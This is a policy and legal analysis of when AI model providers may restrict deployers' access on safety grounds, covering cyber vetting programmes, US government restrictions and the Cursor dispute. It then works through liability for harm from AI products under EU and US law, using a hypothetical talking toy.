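Minimum safeguards limit what every deployer can do with a model. For a few dangerous capabilities, providers also choose which customers get access. Safety can justify this if the provider sets its criteria in advance and applies them to its own products too. Otherwise, a provider could refuse a competitor and call the refusal a safety measure.

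### Why the same request can deserve two answers

A model that finds security holes in a hospital's software can help the hospital close them or help a criminal break in. Both might send the same request, so a filter that reads only the text has to allow both or block both. A provider that knows who is asking, and why, can help only the hospital. It also needs to know how well the hospital protects its account, because a thief with the hospital's password would get the same help.

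Timing also matters, because early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would match its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release their models without safeguards. Anthropic said its first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

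But this argument only justifies a head start. Once criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, withholding it from ordinary security firms mainly hurts defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced security tools, but by June it had selected about 200 organisations for access. A responsible security firm that Anthropic had not selected had to compete with firms that had access.

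### How vetting works

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners first had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not specify. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also kept an allow-list. Its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. These priorities are sensible, but a start-up can't tell from them what it would have to do to qualify.

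Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is more open because security teams can apply. *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers of access. API customers and large organisations can apply for any tier, while subscribers on cheaper plans can apply only for Defense Access. Nobody needs approval to review code or patch known flaws, but *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that filters may interrupt other work, such as analysing malware.

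Approval does not remove every restriction. In September, Anthropic (2026) told an approved customer that developing ransomware and stealing data on a large scale remained prohibited. The approval covered only the account named in the letter. Life scientists apply through a separate programme.

Vetted customers now differ from ordinary ones mainly in the safeguards they face. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. A law that guaranteed equal access to models but ignored safeguards would therefore miss much of the inequality. Outside the fields that safeguards restrict, ordinary customers lose little. On a test of scientific research, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

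Under OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, models refuse approved defenders less often, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm, according to its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*. Higher tiers offer more permissive models, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI promises to use objective criteria and identity checks, and to admit legitimate users "of all sizes". Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative.

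Vetting can favour a provider's own products over deployers' products, even if the provider does not intend it to. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI warned it might limit access through outside platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. That is a genuine safety concern, but it applies to almost any deployer that has its own users.

One solution is to restrict what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a security alert or a suggested patch. The user cannot ask the model to write an attack, so a deployer could safely serve people Anthropic has not vetted.

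Anthropic's own tool, Claude Security, got Mythos 5 on 21 August, while partners' tools were "coming soon". Checking that each partner's tool is hard to abuse takes time, which could explain some of the delay. Under a parity rule, Anthropic would have to show that the whole delay came from these checks and not from a wish to launch first.

### When the government restricts access

In 2026, the US government also began to influence who could use new models, under a framework it has not published. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

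The framework comes from an executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary system and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order requires security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the system. Deployers cannot see the test, so they can't predict which models the government might delay.

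On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, although the Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. Deployers that had built products on Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks, however carefully they had used it. Both models returned on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations". According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), Mythos 5's successor was still unavailable to foreign organisations in September.

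The legal basis was doubtful. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review called the export rules a "strained fit", partly because the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights (a model's parameters).

Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government also vetted them. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. Deployers outside the group therefore waited at least 12 days for a model that competitors in the group could already use.

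OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as involuntary licensing in practice. Some in the industry wanted to return to the previous administration's approach to regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). RANE warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. Reddy treats the episode as a question of AI sovereignty for countries outside the United States, since decisions in Washington can determine which models their companies may use.

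A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* thought officials were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a secret system could give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

A nondiscrimination law would have to say what a provider should do when officials ask it to favour certain customers. The Vanderbilt draft's exception for other laws and court orders might not cover OpenAI's decision, because the government had only made a request. Congress could extend the exception to written government requests, but it should require the government to publish them or let a court review them. Otherwise, a provider could defend almost any exclusion by pointing to a private request from an official.

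### Was the Cursor decision about safety?

There are good reasons to take OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, at face value. Outsiders could check both breaches OpenAI cited. OpenAI added that the terms xAI had broken resembled xAI's own, so SpaceX could hardly call them unreasonable. OpenAI also linked its concern about Astra to its work on models with critical hacking abilities, where the customer's identity matters most.

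OpenAI had also suspended FoloToy, which made the Kumma teddy bear and did not compete with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to keep supplying Cursor once SpaceX accepted stronger protections, which would be an odd choice if it had wanted to remove a competitor.

The first argument against this is that training a model on OpenAI's answers mainly harms OpenAI, by helping a competitor catch up. It could also endanger the public if the new model lacked safeguards, but OpenAI did not argue that in its notice. The second argument is that FoloToy had broken the rules itself, whereas OpenAI accused only Cursor's new sister companies of doing so.

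OpenAI's plan would also have done little to keep its existing models out of Cursor, because users could have entered their own API keys after the contract ended. Anthropic had responded to a similar worry more narrowly, by blocking xAI's staff but continuing to supply Cursor.

OpenAI may well have had both motives. An investigator would do better to ask whether OpenAI would have done the same to a customer with the same record and no competing product than to look for its "real" reason. That search would probably fail, because executives can sincerely believe in a decision that also helps their business.

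### Five ways to test a safety reason

Published criteria would make that comparison easier. If OpenAI had announced in advance that a serious breach by a parent or sister company could end a customer's access, its decision would look less like a response to a rival's purchase. The criteria must be specific, since a provider can stretch a word like "trusted" to fit any decision. But providers should be able to keep their methods for detecting misuse secret, because attackers could use them to avoid detection.

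A provider should also give the deployer its reasons in writing. OpenAI did this publicly, whereas xAI's staff first learned of their exclusion when Claude stopped working. Written reasons commit the provider to an explanation that later evidence may contradict. But they are weak protection by themselves, because a company with good lawyers can find a safety reason for almost any refusal.

A safety justification is harder to fake when the provider must apply the same rule to its own products. If Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for an outside security tool, it would have to explain why Claude Security could use it. Anthropic could answer that Claude Security only scans code its customers own, and that a person must approve every patch. An outside tool with the same restrictions should then get access too. This test is less useful for Cursor, because OpenAI's concern was about Cursor's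 owner, and OpenAI has no such concern about itself. An investigator would instead have to look at how OpenAI treated other customers with similar histories.

Independent review is necessary when the evidence is confidential. If a provider suspects a deployer of helping hackers, showing the deployer the evidence could help it avoid detection. A reviewer could see the evidence and tell the deployer only whether it justified the provider's decision. In an emergency, the provider should be able to cut off access first and have the review within days. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, so a review could have finished before the cut-off.

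Finally, a restriction could expire unless the provider renewed it with current evidence. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months could set the date for reconsidering who may use Mythos-level security tools. In Cursor's case, a 90-day limit starting with OpenAI's notice would have ended in late November, about a week before the companies announced their new agreement. Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, will last longer than 90 days, but restrictions on them should be easy to renew.

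The same tests would suit government restrictions. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

### What happened to fair access to banks?

American banks had turned away whole lawful industries, such as gun makers and private prisons, sometimes under pressure from campaigners. In January 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, completed a rule meant to replace these blanket refusals with individual decisions. It would have applied mainly to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

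Under the OCC's *Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021), a bank that offered a service could refuse it to a customer only if the customer failed "quantitative, impartial risk-based standards" that the bank had set in advance. The bank also had to document the failure. It could still choose not to offer a service at all.

The OCC's rule had three weaknesses that would matter in a similar rule for model providers. First, it did not specifically ban refusals that kept a customer from competing or that helped a business in which the bank had a financial interest. The first draft included this ban, which is the clause a deployer would need most, but the OCC dropped it after commenters called it vague and unworkable. Second, the final rule did not require banks to explain refusals to customers. Third, customers could not sue.

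The third weakness was that a bank could present a prejudice as a quantified risk. The OCC defined quantified risks as "measurable, auditable, and falsifiable", but it said banks could measure even reputation risk, for instance by forecasting how many people would see negative news stories. It also accepted a list of banned merchants as a measurement, with merchants scored 0 if they were on the list and 1 if they weren't, provided the list was based on metrics. A model provider could similarly give every company owned by a competitor a high risk score.

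The rule never took effect. The OCC (2021) paused its publication eight days after President Biden took office. The idea returned in August 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to stop "debanking", the refusal of services over customers' views or lawful businesses. In 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, barred their examiners from penalising banks over reputation risk. The OCC (2026) said concern for reputation could be a "pretext" for excluding law-abiding customers. Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) recounts that the regulators had never managed to define reputation risk clearly, so supervision sometimes depended on their staff's personal views.

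But the 2026 rule restrains regulators and does not require banks to serve anyone. A bill that would require banks to make individual, impartial decisions was still in committee as of Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). Three states have passed their own laws.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Reasons for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2021 (never took effect) | Mainly banks with at least $100 billion in assets | Refusals only under standards set in advance | None |
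| OCC and FDIC, 2026 | The two regulators | No penalties for banks over reputation risk | None |
| Florida | Financial institutions | No refusals over politics, religion or business sector | None, but the institution must certify its compliance every year |
| Tennessee | Financial institutions with over $100 billion in assets, and insurers; loans exempt | Similar to Florida | Within 30 days of a request |
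| Idaho | Financial institutions and payment processors with over $100 billion in assets | No refusals over listed grounds, such as religion or lawful gun sales | Within 14 days of a request |

In October 2026, the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had used policies without clear, objective criteria at some point since 2020. The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, but *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes a weaker finding, that such policies *may* have led to refusals. The OCC was also carrying out a president's order to look for debanking. Still, the report supports publishing criteria, because without them customers and regulators cannot easily tell prejudice from caution.

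The state deadlines show that large companies can give reasons for their decisions, but many deployers would need those reasons sooner. Windsurf had less than a week's notice before it lost its capacity, so even an answer within 14 days could have come too late. A law for model providers should require them to include their reasons in the notice.

### Lawful uses a provider considers unethical

A provider that objects to smoking could bar all customers from using its model to write cigarette advertisements, or it could refuse to serve tobacco companies at all, even for tasks like payroll. The first policy restricts a use and can apply equally to every customer. The second excludes customers because of their business, which Florida's banking law forbids banks to do.

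A nondiscrimination duty should allow the first kind of refusal. A provider has a stronger claim than a bank to follow its conscience, because a bank only holds the tobacco company's money, while the model would write the advertisement. One commenter on the OCC's rule wanted banks to be free to consider the morality of a customer's lawful business, but the final rule recognised only risks to the bank.

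The same distinction would protect a provider that bans certain military uses for all its customers, because equal treatment does not require it to sell the military a use it denies everyone else. Anthropic's attempt to negotiate such limits led to a long dispute with the Defense Department, which tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Officials also may not force a provider to refuse service against its conscience. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by threatening companies to make them suppress views the officials dislike.

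A ban on a use can still have a hidden commercial motive. A provider that prohibited outside coding agents while selling its own would fail the test of equal application. It would pass if it banned a use in which it had no business, such as gambling. A gambling company could then look for another provider. But if one provider became dominant, its moral views could determine which lawful businesses had access to the best models. A legislature could reasonably give such a provider less freedom to refuse lawful uses, while still letting it refuse dangerous ones.

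## Who would answer for harm under equal terms?

When an AI product injures someone, a nondiscrimination duty would affect which legal defenses work, though it would not settle who is liable. A provider would struggle to blame a deployer for lacking a safeguard that the provider kept for its own products, but could more easily blame one that declined a safeguard offered to everyone. A duty to serve every deployer is riskier, because providers could use it to argue that they should bear less liability.

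### Why each company can blame the other

Suppose a talking toy tells a five-year-old where her parents keep their pills, and she swallows some. The provider trained the model. The toymaker wrote its hidden instructions, chose to sell the toy to small children and decided how long a conversation could last. Each company can say, perhaps correctly, that the toy would have been safe if the other had done its job.

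Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company adapting a model may know little about how the provider built it, and that the provider cannot predict every adaptation. They cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a toymaker that fine-tunes a model could make its toy more dangerous without noticing. They found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from such changes, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a change caused the harm.

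Teichmann would divide legal duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The table applies these criteria to the toy.

| Criterion | Provider | Toymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Trains the model and runs its built-in filters | Sets the instructions, the length of conversations and any extra filters |
| Foreseeability | Can foresee that safeguards weaken in long conversations | Can foresee that a small child will talk for an hour and believe the answers |
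| Benefit | Earns fees from this toy and many other products | Earns most of the toy's price |
| Capability | Can retrain the model | Can test the finished toy, or stop selling it |

Teichmann expects that under these criteria nobody can escape responsibility by blaming someone else. The criteria work well for assigning separate tasks, such as retraining the model and testing the toy, but less well for dividing compensation, because every criterion applies to both companies. For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the faulty feature and can fix it. Here the provider could have improved the model and the toymaker could have ended conversations after ten minutes, so a court would probably have to hold both responsible.

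### What EU law requires providers to tell deployers

The EU's AI Act already gives deployers a common minimum of information. Under Article 53(1)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must give companies that intend to build its model into an AI system enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the provider's acceptable use rules, the maximum input size and the origin of the training data.

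A start-up must therefore receive the same listed items as the provider's largest customer. But the provider may tell a favoured deployer more, and receiving the documentation does not entitle a deployer to buy the model. The list leaves out test results, filters and behaviour in long conversations. A toymaker could argue that it needs that information to understand the model's limitations, though the provider may withhold trade secrets.

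According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them with fines a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties took effect. The documentation duty does not cover free open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

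Since August 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has also required providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to the model, so they protect the users of every deployer's product. But "systemic" refers to large-scale harm, so harm from one badly designed toy might not qualify.

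A deployer that changes a model enough becomes a provider under the Act. Freshfields explains that the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes there is one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original computing power would be at about a thirty-third of the threshold. A toymaker could therefore undo much of a model's refusal training without becoming its provider.

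The Act's strictest duties would apply to the toymaker only if the toy counted as high-risk, and the EU has postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates: 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until those dates, the Commission can fine a provider for inadequate documentation, but the high-risk rules do not penalise a toymaker that ignores good documentation.

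### Compensation in the EU

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate the child. She would rely on the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability for defective products* (2024). It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. She would have to prove that the toy was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The directive's preamble confirms that software is a product even if it runs in the cloud.

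The child could claim against the toymaker for a defect in any part of the toy, including the model. She could also claim against the provider if the model was a defective component that made the toy defective. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either, and no contract between them can reduce that amount.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a business whose coding tool deleted its files.

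Providers have at least two arguments that courts have yet to settle. The preamble says that information is not a product, so a provider could argue that the model's answer was only information. The child could reply that her claim concerns the software that produced the answer, and the preamble holds manufacturers responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behaviour. A provider could also argue that a model it released in November 2026 falls under the old directive, even if the toy first went on sale in 2027. The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product.

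The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue companies that had broken the AI Act, but it withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) examines the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules.

### The position in the United States

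American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have only begun to apply it to AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that courts are treating chatbots as products. They expect that Section 230, the statute that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, will probably not cover what companies' models write.

Garcia v. Character Technologies, the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, shows how a company further up the supply chain can be sued. The boy's mother also sued Google, and in May 2025 the judge let her argue that Google had supplied a component of the chatbot. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. The mother alleged that the underlying model originated at Google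 and that the app could not have run without Google's chips and cloud service. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases without admitting liability (Fortune, 2026), so no court decided whether she was right.

VandeHei and Allen point out that a company's honest warnings help plaintiffs prove it foresaw the harm, so they expect company lawyers to discourage such warnings. A list of required disclosures, like Annex XII, limits the problem because providers cannot omit the listed items to protect themselves in court.

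Congress may also act. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties sought to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### One injury under three arrangements

Suppose the provider's own app uses a filter that rechecks the whole conversation as it grows, and that this filter would have stopped the toy's answer about the pills. The toymaker sold an unsafe toy, so it is liable under the EU directive whatever its arrangement with the provider. The provider's liability depends on why the toy lacked the filter.

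If the toymaker declined the filter to save money, the provider can blame the toy's design, because the directive exempts a component maker that proves the defect came from the design of the finished product. In a similar American case, Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999), a bus company declined an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus later injured one of its drivers. New York's highest court rejected the claim that the manufacturer should have made the alarm standard, because the buyer knew the product well and knew the alarm was available, the buses could be reasonably safe without it, and the buyer could weigh the risk.

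A small toymaker may not meet the first of those conditions, because it may not know that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards. The provider would have a much better defence if it had explained this danger than if it had only listed the filter with a price. A court might also doubt that the model was reasonably safe without the filter if the provider knew its customer made toys.

If the provider never offered the filter, it can still argue that the toymaker should have built its own or limited the length of conversations. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the provider's safer app would not prove that the model was defective. But the app would be strong evidence that the provider knew of the danger and could reduce it, and the provider could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the defect.

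A provider's breach of an equal-terms law might not help the child's case. The directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A competition rule like the Vanderbilt draft probably would not count as such a requirement, but a minimum set of safeguards for children's products would.

If the law required the provider to serve the toymaker, the provider might argue that it had no choice. The directive exempts a company if compliance with the law caused the defect, but under the preamble, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for it. A duty to sell the model would not meet this test if the provider could have switched the filter on. The provider might meet the test if the law entitled the toymaker to the unfiltered version because a hospital had received it. A rule that required identical treatment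 regardless of use could therefore relieve the provider of liability it would otherwise have.

How much a provider has to pay can depend on the deployer's finances as well as on fault. Suppose a court finds both companies liable, awards the child €600,000 and assigns a quarter of the responsibility to the provider. The provider's share is €150,000, but if the toymaker can pay only €100,000, the provider has to pay the other €500,000. It therefore has a reason to avoid careless deployers with little money. A duty to serve would stop it from turning them away but leave it liable for what they can't pay. The provider could require all makers of children's products to carry insurance. A nondiscrimination duty should allow this, although small toymakers would find the insurance hardest to afford.

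Contracts also affect who finally pays claims for harm. A large deployer may persuade the provider to cover them, while a start-up may have to promise to cover the provider's losses. A nondiscrimination duty should apply to these promises, because they can be worth more to a deployer than a discount.

### Would a duty to serve weaken the provider's responsibility?

Common carriers traditionally had to pay for goods they lost, but they were much less liable for what customers did with their service. In Anderson v. New York Telephone (1974), a customer recorded messages defaming a bishop, and anyone could hear them by dialling a number. New York's highest court held that the telephone company was not liable, because it had played no part in creating the messages.

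A provider with a duty to serve would lose control over which customers it supplies. American courts can hold a supplier liable for handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, as when someone lends a car to a drunk driver. If the law had forced a provider to supply a careless toymaker, the provider would have a good defense against such a claim. But it would still train the model and run its filters, and the model would generate the words the child heard. The telephone cases give little reason to excuse the provider for faults in the model, its filters or its output.

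Even a duty of equal treatment could weaken some claims against providers. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing services generally available to the public. A provider that had to treat all deployers alike could more easily describe its service as routine. In Garcia, the judge allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies, because the mother alleged that Google had helped considerably and actually knew of the danger. Describing the service as routine would not defeat a product liability claim, which does not depend on the provider's knowledge.

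Providers might also ask for legal immunity in return for serving everyone. Individual EU countries could not exempt them from product liability, because the Product Liability Directive forbids national laws that limit that liability, but the EU could amend the directive. The US Congress could also grant immunity, as it did for online platforms in 1996.

A duty limited to equal safeguards largely avoids this problem. The provider could still refuse risky customers, or suspend them as OpenAI suspended FoloToy, so it would have little basis for claiming that the law forced it to supply them. It would also have to offer the toymaker its long-conversation filter. But a provider could offer dozens of optional safeguards, explain few of them, and blame deployers for whatever they declined. A compulsory minimum for children's products would prevent this for the most important safeguards.

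If a legislature imposed a duty to deal on a dominant provider, it should state that the duty does not limit claims for injury. It should also let the provider refuse a deployer that won't accept the safeguards its product needs. The provider could then require the filter before supplying the toymaker, and could not blame the law if it failed to.
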